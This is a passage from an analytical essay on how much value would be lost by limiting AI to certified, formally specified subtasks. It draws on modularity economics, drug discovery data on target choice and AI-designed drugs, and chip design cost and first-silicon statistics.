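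Creating the architecture also costs money, because someone must write the *design rules*, the decisions that every module must conform to. Gamba and Fusari (2009) note in *Valuing modularity as a real option* that this cost usually rises with the number of modules. For each possible pair of modules, the architect must either define an interface or make sure the two don't interact. Quadrupling the number of modules from 25 to 100 doubles the value of the options but raises the number of possible pairs from 300 to 4,950.

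### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the team can test each module's worth by itself. With 25 modules and 25 candidates for each, testing them separately takes 625 tests. If the team can judge a candidate's worth only in the finished system, it has to compare 25²⁵ combinations, or about 9 × 10³⁴.

Certificates alone do not satisfy this assumption. If a million lookup blocks are each proved to always return the right port, the proofs don't show which block is best. To pick the best, the team needs a measure that tracks value closely, such as the block's area or power use. If the measure tracks value only loosely, many of the extra trials are wasted. Such measures exist for some blocks, and the specification can include them, for example by requiring a correct block below a certain area. For other blocks, a person has to write a new specification for each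 new trial.

The trials also have to differ. Designs from a single AI may share the same strengths and weaknesses. If each pair of designs has a correlation of 0.75, Q(k) falls by half. For a million trials, it is then 2.4 instead of 4.86, not much more than for 25 independent trials.

The figure of 2.5 also depends heavily on how good the rare best designs are. A normal distribution always leaves a slim chance of a better design. If physics sets a ceiling, and all values within a fixed range are equally likely, 25 trials already come close to the top, and going to a million adds only 8%. If outcomes follow an exponential distribution, where very large successes are more common than under a normal one, the same increase in trials multiplies the value by 4.8.

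People usually can't tell which of these cases applies. Companies that tried to use the model kept asking where to get σ, and Baldwin eventually concluded that for many technologies there is no reliable way to estimate it. The model also adds up the modules' contributions, which is wrong when one module is a bottleneck for the rest. So the formula shows how the value of options grows with modules and trials under stated conditions, but it can't be used to put a dollar figure on a real project.

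### IBM's System/360

The case Baldwin and Clark studied most closely was IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. Russell (2012) recounts in *Modularity* that IBM was selling seven models in 1960, made in different places and with many incompatible components. The new family replaced them with machines that ran the same programs and used interchangeable printers, terminals and storage devices. Customers could choose a combination to suit their needs and change it later. Fortune magazine called the project a "$5,000,000,000 gamble". It paid off, and IBM's net income doubled between 1965 and 1969.

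The sceptics have good reason to cite this story in support of their view. A better disk drive for one of the old models would have been no use to the owners of the other six. Decisions about the whole family of computers made a good drive valuable to everyone, and IBM's managers had to make and pay for those decisions before they knew how customers would respond.

Later events favour the defenders. IBM's interfaces were simple and it could not patent them, so other firms began to make drives and memories that plugged into IBM's processors. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry, and four-fifths of them made modules rather than whole systems. That year, the combined market value of the many smaller firms overtook IBM's. The makers of plug-in devices took IBM's architecture as given, much as an AI limited to certified subtasks would have to, and still created a great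 deal of value. But they also decided which modules to make and what customers wanted from them, whereas someone would have to tell the AI both.

Baldwin has accepted the criticism that one company's history can't show that the architecture caused the industry to break up. Russell calls Baldwin and Clark's account an "origin myth" because computer designers were already using modular ideas before System/360.

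Russell's other case, from the building industry, turned out differently. In 1936 the industrialist Albert Farwell Bemis proposed that all building components should come in multiples of four inches, so that any maker's window would fit any maker's wall. An industry committee issued a standard in 1945, and some government programmes required it, but private builders were free to ignore it. By the 1970s many were selling prefabricated buildings whose parts did not fit other makers' buildings, because closed systems earned higher profits. An interface creates options only if enough firms follow it, and the availability of good components does not ensure that they will.

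### When the boundaries are in the wrong place

Intel's Itanium processor shows what happens when modules interact in ways their designers didn't expect. Up to 500 people worked on it, in groups that each designed one piece of the chip. When they first fitted the pieces together in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, but the modules kept growing as the designs became more detailed, and Intel eventually had to adopt a new manufacturing process. Then the engineers found that speeding up the slowest signals in one module disrupted the timing in others, and a single change could create work for several hundred people.

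*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004), which uses Itanium as its example, simulates the problem. The simulated system consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions in five groups of six, with strong interactions within each group and a few weak ones between groups. The designers don't know the grouping, and divide the decisions into between one and 30 modules. In each round, every module's team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that improves its own module. Performance runs from 0 to 1 and starts at about 0.5.

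After 100 rounds, designers who had correctly divided the system into five modules reached an average performance of 0.680. Small errors did little harm, since three or six modules gave statistically the same result. With a single module, performance rose slowly but steadily to 0.663. With 30 modules, it fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and hardly improved after the tenth round, because each team's improvements kept disrupting the others. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure of the true structure should choose too few modules rather than too many.

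Every change the teams accepted improved their own module by its own measure. Certifying these improvements would not have helped, and faster teams would only have cycled through changes more quickly, without overall progress. This is a warning against reading the √j in the option formula as a reason to keep dividing.

The simulation also offers some support for the restricted AI. The designers who left the system as one module reached 0.685 after 1,000 rounds, slightly above the level that the correct division had reached after 100. Their mistake slowed them down but didn't keep them from reaching similar quality. If an AI makes each round much cheaper, a cautious team can choose a few large modules and search within them for longer, provided it can still write specifications for modules that large.

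Ethiraj and Levinthal also let firms copy each other's better modules. When firms both copied modules and adjusted their own, designs with the correct division reached 0.718, while those with 15 or 30 modules barely improved on their starting point. When firms only copied whole modules, having too many modules did less harm than having too few. Ordering finished blocks from an AI resembles copying more than adjusting, but Ethiraj and Levinthal found it difficult to identify real firms that only copy.

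Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, replicated this model and compared it with a rival one. For managers who don't know whether their modules match the task's real structure, they recommend changing several decisions at once inside one module and having someone with a view of the whole organisation judge the result. This protects against changes that improve one module but damage others. It also loses much of the benefit of modules, because teams can no longer work in parallel and each trial needs a test of the whole.

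### When the architecture has to change

A division that was right for years can become wrong. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described how this happens in a 1990 study of companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon. They used the term *architectural innovation* for a change that leaves the main components much as they were but alters how they work together. Such changes looked minor, but the leading firm repeatedly lost its position because of them.

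Kasper Instruments, for example, led the market for aligners in which the mask carrying the pattern touched the silicon. In the next generation, a tiny gap separated the two. The new machines had nearly the same components as the old ones, but the accuracy of the gap now depended on how several of them interacted. When Kasper's engineers examined Canon's successful new machine, they dismissed it as a copy of their own.

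Henderson and Clark's explanation is that a company organises itself around its product. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, quotes their assumption that organisations' knowledge and communication "come to mirror the internal structure of the product they are designing". A firm with a lens group and a mechanics group becomes very good at lenses and mechanics but stops asking how the two should connect. Baldwin and Lyra Colfer later reviewed 142 cases and found that the organisation mirrored the product in about two-thirds.

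A company that relied on an AI that does only certified subtasks could make the same mistake. It would get excellent parts for its existing architecture, and each success would give it a reason to keep ordering parts to the old specifications. A perfect lens would not have saved Kasper. But competitors could use the same AI, including a newcomer with a better architecture and no component experts. The AI might therefore make architectural innovation more common, even though it could not propose a new architecture.

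### Why mechanical products are harder to divide

Most of the evidence for the option model comes from computers, and the engineer Daniel Whitney has argued that, for physical reasons, mechanical products can't be modular in the same way. Digital circuits can process information with very little power. The input of a logic gate draws so little current that connecting it hardly affects the gate before it. A designer can therefore describe each gate once, check it once and use it millions of times.

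Mechanical parts often have to transmit the power that the product exists to deliver. A gearbox resists the engine's rotation, so neither behaves the same alone as it does in the car. Heat, vibration and wear grow with the power, and they cross module boundaries whether or not the interface specification covers them. Designers also save weight and space by making one part do several jobs. A car's body carries loads, absorbs crashes and keeps out noise, and using a separate module for each job would make the car heavier.

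Carmakers have still taken a strong interest in modularity. In a study of the industry, MacDuffie (2013) distinguishes modularity as a property of a product from modularity as a frame managers use to interpret it. The distinction matters because calling a dashboard a module doesn't remove its interactions with the rest of the car.

Whitney's contrast is one of degree, since even in Itanium, a digital chip, modules competed for space and disrupted each other's timing. But if he is right, an AI limited to certified subtasks could independently improve many blocks in a switch chip but few in a gearbox, whose specification would have to describe much of the car.

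## Choosing the right subtask, tested on drug discovery

A module can have a clean boundary and still be the wrong one to improve. If customers reject a switch chip because it uses too much power, a bigger lookup table won't win them over, even if it is proven correct. The architecture may be fine, since the chip needs a lookup block and the team connected it correctly, but the team chose the wrong subtask.

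Drugs are a good test of how much value comes from choosing the right subtask. Most pills have one active molecule, so there is little architecture to confound the result. A molecule can also meet every requirement its designers set and still not help patients.

### From target to approval

A drug programme usually starts with a *target*, a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists test many molecules to find some that bind to it, then repeatedly alter the most promising ones so that they bind more tightly, last longer in the body and don't affect other proteins. Candidates are tested in cells and animals, then in three phases of human trials. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to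 3,000. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

Chemists can quickly measure how tightly a molecule binds and how pure a sample is, and they can quickly test whether a proposed synthesis route (the series of reactions that makes the molecule) works. These jobs are the closest thing in drug discovery to certified subtasks. Nobody can quickly check whether the target was worth choosing, because that requires finding out whether patients get better.

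Even the quick checks are weaker than certificates, because a laboratory result covers only the samples and conditions tested, while a proof covers every case. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes a review of 57 drug projects, more than two-thirds of which had major discrepancies with the published findings. In another review, researchers could reproduce the main result of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. Such findings often concern a target's role in a disease, which is much harder to establish than binding, so the figures probably exaggerate how often a simple binding test is wrong.

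A drug also has to do more than bind. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, notes that the search for a ligand (a molecule that binds) considers only some of the properties a drug needs.

### How much a better test is worth

The history of drug discovery seems to count against expecting much from cheaper components. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and the cost of screening them against a protein later fell tenfold. Yet inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a model in *When Quality Beats Quantity* to explain how both could happen.

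In the model, each drug candidate has a score Y on a test that a company can run now and a true quality R that becomes known only much later, for instance when a regulator rules on the drug. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's *predictive validity*. The company keeps candidates that score above a threshold, and testing more candidates lets it set the threshold higher. Scannell and Bosley calculated what fraction of the kept candidates are good enough to succeed. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved that fraction more than testing ten times as many candidates did. When ρ was very low, testing more candidates hardly helped.

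A simpler calculation on the same assumptions gives a feel for the sizes. Measure Y and R in standard deviations from the average candidate. If they follow a joint normal distribution, then

*R = ρY + noise*

where the noise averages zero whatever Y is. A company that tests n candidates and picks the top scorer gets an average Y of Q(n), the best-of-n figure from the option model. The noise averages out, so the expected true quality of its pick is *ρ·Q(n)*. Q(1,000) is 3.24 and Q(1,000,000) is 4.86.

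| Correlation of test with real outcome (ρ) | Expected quality, best of 1,000 | Expected quality, best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

A company with 1,000 candidates and a test whose ρ is 0.4 can raise the expected quality of its pick by half, either by testing a thousand times as many candidates or by finding a test with a ρ of 0.6. The gains multiply, so doing both gives 2.25 times the original expected quality. Even a ρ of 0.5 would raise expected quality more than testing 20 times as many candidates.

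An AI that solves certified subtasks works on Y. It can supply huge numbers of molecules with scores as high as chemistry allows, but ρ depends on which target and test people chose. A certificate could still raise ρ a little. If measurement error accounts for half the variation in a test's scores, eliminating it would raise a ρ of 0.4 to 0.57. ρ would still fall short of 1 because a molecule can meet the specification without helping a patient, and checking the specification more carefully would not change that.

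More specifications don't necessarily help either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a company with a single test that correlated at 0.9 with the outcome had to screen 14 candidates for each real success. With three tests in a row, all correlated at 0.6 with the outcome and with each other, it had to screen 70, and a smaller share of the candidates it kept were good. A second test can even make decisions worse if its results correlate closely with the first test's but only weakly with the outcome. So a molecule with ten certificates for closely related properties may be hardly more likely to succeed than a molecule with one.

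Most of the correlations in the model are unknown, because companies drop nearly all drug candidates before anyone learns their true quality. Scannell and Bosley's explanation for the rising costs is therefore a hypothesis. They suggest that where a test predicts patient outcomes well, companies find good drugs, the disease stops being commercially interesting, and research moves to diseases with less predictive tests. Competition from those good drugs may also account for some of the rise, since a new drug has to beat them.

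### What a well-chosen target is worth

The best evidence on the value of choosing targets comes from human genetics. If people who carry a certain variant of a gene get a disease unusually often, the protein that the gene encodes is probably involved in the disease. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) searched for published genetic links between the target and the disease in 29,476 pairs that companies had worked on since 2000. Among programmes that reached human trials, those with a genetic link were 2.6 times as likely as those without one to get from phase 1 to the market. When the link came from an inherited disease with a known causal gene, they were 3.7 times as likely. The advantage was greatest in phases 2 and 3, where companies find out whether a drug works.

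Companies were barely using this information. Only 4.8% of the pairs in active trials had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of abandoned pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials that stopped early had less genetic support than other trials.

In most of these cases, the genetic evidence appeared after the programme had started, so it is unlikely that companies simply worked harder on the supported targets. However, this also means that the results do not show what would happen if companies chose targets because of their genetic support. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises this objection to earlier estimates of the same kind. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*,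 tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

A factor of 2.6 also doesn't mean that a gene linked to a disease is likely to yield a drug. Minikel and colleagues found that marketed drugs act on four of the 19 genes behind rare inherited forms of type 2 diabetes. Large population studies have linked 862 genes to the disease, but these include only three further targets of marketed drugs. Genetics improves the odds among programmes that were already promising enough to enter trials, but someone still has to decide which few of the hundreds of genes to pursue.

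### Free molecules or better targets

Costs by stage allow a rough comparison between choosing better and making components cheaper. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues estimated what a large drug company spends at each stage for every drug it launches, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years.

| Stage | Success rate | Cost per launched drug ($ million) |
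|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that bind | 80% | 94 |
| Narrowing them down | 75% | 166 |
| Refining the best ones | 85% | 414 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 69% | 150 |
| Phase 1 | 54% | 273 |
| Phase 2 | 34% | 319 |
| Phase 3 | 70% | 314 |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 48 |
| **Total** | | **1,778** |

If an AI eliminated the cost of the first three stages, where chemists find and refine the molecule, the cost of a launched drug would fall by $674 million, or 38%. If the company instead chose better targets and doubled its success rate in phase 2 to 68%, it would need half as many programmes at every stage up to and including phase 2, and the cost would fall by $708 million, or 40%.

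The two figures are almost equal, which counts against the sceptical view that components hardly matter. But the first is a ceiling that no AI could reach, since chemists would still have to make and test the molecules. The second is within the range that Minikel and colleagues' results suggest, if there are enough good targets. The table is also old. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives a total of up to $2.6 billion per drug. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who says the biggest costs are in phases 2 and 3, where much of the money goes on recruiting patients and running hundreds of trial sites. If trials have become a larger share of the total, free molecules now save a smaller share of it.

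### AI-designed drugs in trials

Many drug companies have been running something like this experiment by using AI mainly to design molecules. An early count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the historical average. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, roughly the historical average, though few drugs had got that far.

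We would expect that pattern if AI produces better molecules for targets that are no better than usual. In Paul and colleagues' table, raising the phase 1 success rate from 54% to 85% would still cut the cost of a launched drug by about $400 million, or 22%, if later success rates stayed the same. Bilodeau cautions that the early advantage may not last through further testing.

By 2026 the overall assessment was unenthusiastic. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* calls the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade, but AI-derived drugs still get stuck in phase 2 like any others. In the Timmerman Report, the review's team contrasts this with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes. They argue that AlphaFold's problem came with unusually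 suitable data, and that most of the problems that decide whether a drug helps a patient lack such data.

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists three that have reached phase 3 or beyond, and records what AI did for each.

| Drug | Disease | What AI supplied | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Target and molecule | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |
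| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Help with the molecule | Passed phase 3; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improvements to the molecule, an antibody | In phase 3; main results expected from late 2028 |

Rentosertib is the drug that tests whether AI can choose targets. It blocks a protein called TNIK, which a lead investigator says nobody had connected with fibrosis before. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. The phase 3 trial will follow about 320 patients for a year, with results expected in October 2029. Some AI-assisted choices have failed. Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it got no further than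 an early-stage trial.

If rentosertib works, it will be an example of what people give up by limiting AI to certified subtasks. Nobody can write a specification for "a protein that will help these patients if a drug blocks it" that a program could check, so under that limit people would never have released the AI's suggestion of TNIK. For zasocitinib and GB-0895, by contrast, AI worked only on the molecule.

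### When the target is already known

Zasocitinib is also the best-documented case that defenders of the restricted AI have. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. *Therapeutic Potential of Targeting the JAK/STAT Pathway in Psoriasis* reports that a genetic study linked TYK2 to psoriasis in 2010 and that the FDA approved the first drug against it, deucravacitinib, in September 2022. By then it was clear that blocking TYK2 helped people with psoriasis, but nobody knew how much better a second molecule could be.

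Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used physical simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for zasocitinib, which the company identified in 2020. A TYK2 blocker should not block the related JAK proteins, and *Advancing therapeutic frontiers* reports that zasocitinib binds TYK2 more than 1.3 million times as strongly as it binds JAK1. *Tyk2 Targeting in Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases* reports more than 100-fold selectivity for deucravacitinib, but that figure comes from tests in cells, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A laboratory can measure this selectivity long before any patient takes the drug.

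In June 2026 Takeda announced the result of a trial that compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib. Dermatology Times reports that 606 people took one or the other for 16 weeks. Skin cleared completely in more than 35% of those on zasocitinib and about 14% of those on deucravacitinib. The target and the disease were the same, so the gain must come from the molecule and its dose. Zasocitinib's greater selectivity may or may not be the reason. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) notes that Takeda had not published detailed data.

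The $4 billion in that headline is what Takeda paid for the drug. As a measure, it has the usual faults of captured value, and it also covers trials that Nimbus had already run. But the idea of blocking TYK2 was public knowledge and a rival was already selling a drug based on it, so little of the price can have been for choosing the target, and most of it was for a better component.

This fits the formula. Deucravacitinib's success in patients showed that tests against TYK2 predict real results, so ρ is high. A high ρ makes it worthwhile to search through many molecules. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds 1.46 standard deviations of expected quality when ρ is 0.9, but only 0.16 when it is 0.1. People had to select the target only once, and every later team could use that choice without repeating the work.

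Much of the drug business also involves well-established targets. In Minikel and colleagues' data, marketed drugs act on 450 targets, and 42 of those account for 39% of the target-disease pairings that have led to a marketed drug. An AI limited to designing molecules would have plenty to do on targets like these, although these counts don't measure each drug's value to patients.

For some diseases, nobody has found a target that good. PharmaVoice notes that people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs. In 2025 the FDA approved its first new drug for the condition in more than a decade, and one analyst called its potential impact "modest". Better molecules for the known targets might help these patients somewhat, but if those targets have little influence on the disease, even perfect molecules would leave most of it untreated.

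## What components and their integration cost in chip design

Chip designers can get much stronger evidence about their parts than drug companies can, because they describe digital circuits in a formal language and can prove how the circuits behave. Chip companies also buy and sell finished blocks, which gives components a market price. If certified parts aren't worth much in chip design, they are unlikely to be worth much in other physical industries.

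### How a team assembles a chip

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, divide the making of a chip into 13 stages. The team first decides what the chip is for, divides it into blocks and allots each block an area of silicon. Engineers then write code that describes what each circuit does on every tick of the chip's clock, and other engineers check that code. Design software turns the code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and wires them together. After final checks, the team sends the layout to a factory. When the first chips come back two or three months later, engineers test them, mount them on circuit boards and get them working with real software. The software teams start work well before the chips arrive, using machines that imitate the unfinished chip.

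In most large chips, 20–30% of the circuit code is custom. Companies reuse the rest from earlier designs or license it from other firms. Arm sells processor cores, and Synopsys sells hundreds of blocks that connect a chip to other devices, such as controllers for USB, memory and PCIe (a standard high-speed link inside computers). Licensing a PCIe controller costs a fraction of what a company would spend on a dedicated team to design one and show that it complies with the standard. The switch-chip team might license its processor core and PCIe controller but write the lookup block itself, because it hopes to beat its competitors on that part.

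A licensed block is close to a certified subtask. Its specification is often a published standard, and the seller checks the block against it before the buyer sees it. The evidence is usually weaker than a proof, because engineers do most of their checking by simulating the circuit on millions of random inputs.

In one part of the process, though, chip companies already work much as they would with an AI that did only certified subtasks. Each time design software transforms the circuit, for example from code into gates, a separate program proves that the old and new versions behave identically, so engineers don't have to trust the software that made the change. Wong and colleagues credit the automatic conversion of code into gates, which Synopsys began selling in 1987, with a multi-million-fold increase in the complexity of chips. Smaller transistors also explain much of that increase, but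 the example shows that a tool can be very useful without choosing what to build.

### What finished blocks sell for

The ESD Alliance, part of the chip industry association SEMI, collects sales figures from companies that sell design software and licensed blocks, and publishes them as Electronic Design Market Data. In 2025, revenue from licensed blocks was $2.05 billion in the first quarter, $1.83 billion in the second (ESD Alliance, 2025), $1.92 billion in the third (ESD Alliance, 2026) and $2.08 billion in the fourth (ESD Alliance newsletter), or about $7.9 billion for the year. Worldwide chip sales that year were $793 billion (Gartner, 2026), so revenue from licensed blocks was about 1% of chip sales. Excluding Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest makers of memory chips, raises the figure to only 1.3%.

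The low price of blocks doesn't show that they are worth little, because even an indispensable product can sell for a small fraction of the value that depends on it. Design software and related services brought in about $13 billion in the same year, or 1.7% of chip sales, but Wong and colleagues point out that no chip designed since the mid-1980s would exist without such software. Removing it would eliminate close to the value of the whole industry.

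The price is low partly because copying a design costs nothing. Suppose a firm spends $30 million developing a controller and licenses it to 50 chip companies for $1 million each, for $50 million in revenue. If every buyer would otherwise have developed its own controller, together they avoid $1.5 billion of work, 30 times what they paid. The actual saving is smaller, because some buyers would have done without the controller or built a cheaper one, but sales figures include only the $50 million.

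Competition also holds down the prices of design blocks, as it does for laptop glass. Where fewer companies compete, the same kind of block can cost much more. In ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, an employee of a small Korean chip firm complains that a few foreign companies control the blocks for the most advanced chips and won't negotiate their prices.

A chip company commonly pays for a processor core with an upfront fee and then a royalty on each chip it sells. With a royalty of 2%, the core's owner would get 40 cents from a $20 chip. If the chip company later doubled its price because of a better brand, the owner would get 80 cents for the same core. The two firms negotiate the royalty rate, and it doesn't measure how much worse the chip would be with a different core.

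The other 99% of chip sales covers silicon, packaging, marketing and profit, as well as all the design work companies do themselves, so it doesn't measure architecture and integration either. That design work includes blocks they reuse from their own earlier chips, and those blocks have no market price.

In the first quarter of 2026, licensed blocks made up 41% of the sales reported by the ESD Alliance, more than any category of design software, and their sales had grown by 14% in a year. Chip companies evidently find it worthwhile to buy finished blocks, even though they still have to choose and connect them.

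### What a design costs

The most widely quoted estimates of chip design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that IBS assigns about $314 million of the $725 million to software and $154 million to verification. The remaining $257 million, or 35%, covers everything else, from architecture and circuit design to layout and prototypes.

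Sceptics of the restricted AI can count verification spending as integration, because much of it goes on finding out whether blocks work together. Defenders can answer that a certificate replaces the work of checking. Deciding between these views would require splitting the $154 million total between tests of single blocks and tests of the whole chip.

IBS's totals are also far higher than what most companies spend. Shilov says they are for a fairly large chip from a company that owns no earlier designs and has to develop everything itself. ETNews also calls them maximum costs.

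SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* made a similar objection in 2022 to a chart from IDC and McKinsey. SemiAnalysis had worked with several start-ups that made chips on a 7-nanometre process, then close to the most advanced. Each spent $50 million to $75 million on software, design and preparation for manufacturing combined. ETNews reports IBS's figure for a 7-nanometre design as $217 million, about three to four times as much. The start-ups' chips may have been smaller, and SemiAnalysis notes that costs vary wildly with the type of chip. Shilov says that large companies often spend hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, on a family of chips.

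Estimates of chip design costs have drawn complaints since at least 2011. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports that a famous chart of design costs, shown at conferences and reprinted in books, was based on a single design from one company. A 2014 article excerpted by Design & Reuse contrasted projections of $300 million for a leading-edge chip with real costs of about $20 million to $50 million, "providing there is plenty of reusable IP" (ready-made blocks).

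The reuse of finished blocks matters more to the dispute than the total costs do. If reuse explained even half of the gap between $300 million and $50 million, it would be saving $125 million per chip, over 40% of the projected cost. We can't tell whether it explains that much, because the projections may also have assumed a larger chip than most companies build. If it does, companies may already have made the largest savings from cheap components, without AI.

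Reusing blocks also costs money, because engineers have to make them fit together. At about the same time, CDRinfo reported an estimate by the research firm Semico that the cost of integrating separate blocks was growing by 77% a year. That rate would have increased the cost about tenfold in four years, so it can't have lasted long. Staffing has changed in the same direction, but more slowly. SemiWiki reports that between 2014 and 2022 the number of design engineers grew by 50% and the number of verification engineers by 144%, until a typical project had equal numbers of each.

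Design engineers also spend about half their time on verification. If there are as many design engineers as verification engineers, verification takes about three-quarters of their combined time. It makes up only 37% of IBS's budget excluding software. The two figures measure different things, since a budget also includes blocks, design tools and manufacturing, but the gap suggests that IBS's split may understate the work that proofs could replace.

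### How often the first chip works

If the first chips from the factory don't work well enough, the team must correct the design and have more made, which engineers call a respin. A respin needs at least some new masks, the stencils that print each layer of a chip. SemiAnalysis says a full set costs more than $10 million for a 7-nanometre chip and close to $40 million for a 3-nanometre one. The delay can cost even more. Intel's Ice Lake server processor went through six revisions and launched more than two years after engineers first switched it on.

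Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, has surveyed such problems with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on ordinary chips and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can change after manufacture. Only 5% of those working on ordinary chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough to produce, down from 14.4% in 2024 and about 30% for most of the survey's history. These participants said that verification took 49% of project time, and Siemens EDA reports that 97% of their projects included at least one processor, which needs its own software.

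Harry Foster, who leads the study, writes in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that logic errors are still a major cause of respins, but participants also blamed firmware, power, timing, safety and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a chip can fail even though every block is correct, the proofs have succeeded and the software has booted on an emulator. The cause may be an interaction between two parts checked by different teams, or an assumption nobody wrote down. This is some of the best evidence sceptics have. It would be weaker if proofs about separate blocks could be combined into a proof about the whole chip, but even that proof couldn't cover an assumption nobody had stated.

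Earlier editions give more detail about the logic errors. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, which summarises the 2022 results, lists logic as the leading cause of respins, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, timing signals and manufacturing yield. Most digital proofs would not address the analogue or manufacturing problems. Among the logic errors, design mistakes caused more trouble than reused or licensed blocks. Since those blocks now make up most of the code in a typical chip, this suggests that new code is much more likely to contain errors than code that engineers have checked and used before. Certifying new blocks would bring their code closer to the standard of old code, or above it.

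Mistakes in the specification are harder to avoid. Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2023), an article on the same 2022 survey, reports that engineers often complained of specifications that were wrong or incomplete, or that kept changing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys attributes 70% of the respins in the 2024 survey to design errors that resulted from changes in the specification. A certificate does not reveal errors in the specification. But an AI that can redesign a block and prove it correct overnight would reduce the damage when a customer asks for a change late in a project.

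We can't tell from the survey how much each of these problems contributed to the fall in first-silicon success. Siemens EDA warns against reading the results as "independent causal claims", and Foster says the study doesn't establish that any single factor, such as processors, AI accelerators or safety requirements, caused the decline.

The decline in first-silicon success has other plausible explanations. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* notes that in 2024 the decline was especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Some large chipmakers also budget for as many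 as four respins, so a first version that isn't ready for production may be part of their plan.

Siemens EDA has a commercial interest in the results because it sells software for the problem the survey measures. According to its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers for the 2024 survey, which Wilson conducted. Siemens excluded its sales team's customer list from the sample to reduce bias, but it still chose what to ask and which findings to emphasise.

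Siemens also changed how it found participants. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), it used industry lists until 2022, including the members of its own training site, and switched in 2024 to a company that supplies survey participants. However, Siemens's 2024 report described a sample from purchased industry lists, which is hard to reconcile with this account. The fall from 24% in 2022 to 14% in 2024 may therefore partly reflect who answered. The change also seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who are more likely to notice trouble with firmware or power than someone who tests a single block.

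The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable because Siemens used the same recruitment method both times. Even so, 5% of 320 people is only 16. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, but a different mix of projects could. An especially large number of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

### How much of the cost certified subtasks could take over

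IBS's budget allows a rough estimate of the share of design cost that an AI limited to certified subtasks could take over. The dollar amounts for software and verification are IBS's. The $40 million for masks is an assumption based on SemiAnalysis's figure for 3-nanometre chips, and "everything else" is the rest of the budget. All the percentages are assumptions about how much paid work would disappear if the AI could solve any subtask people could specify. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

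| Item | Budget | Low share | Low saving | High share | High saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 314 | 10% | 31 | 50% | 157 |
| Verification | 154 | 25% | 39 | 70% | 108 |
| One set of masks | 40 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Everything else | 217 | 25% | 54 | 60% | 130 |
| Cost of writing specifications | | 30% of savings | −37 | 10% of savings | −40 |
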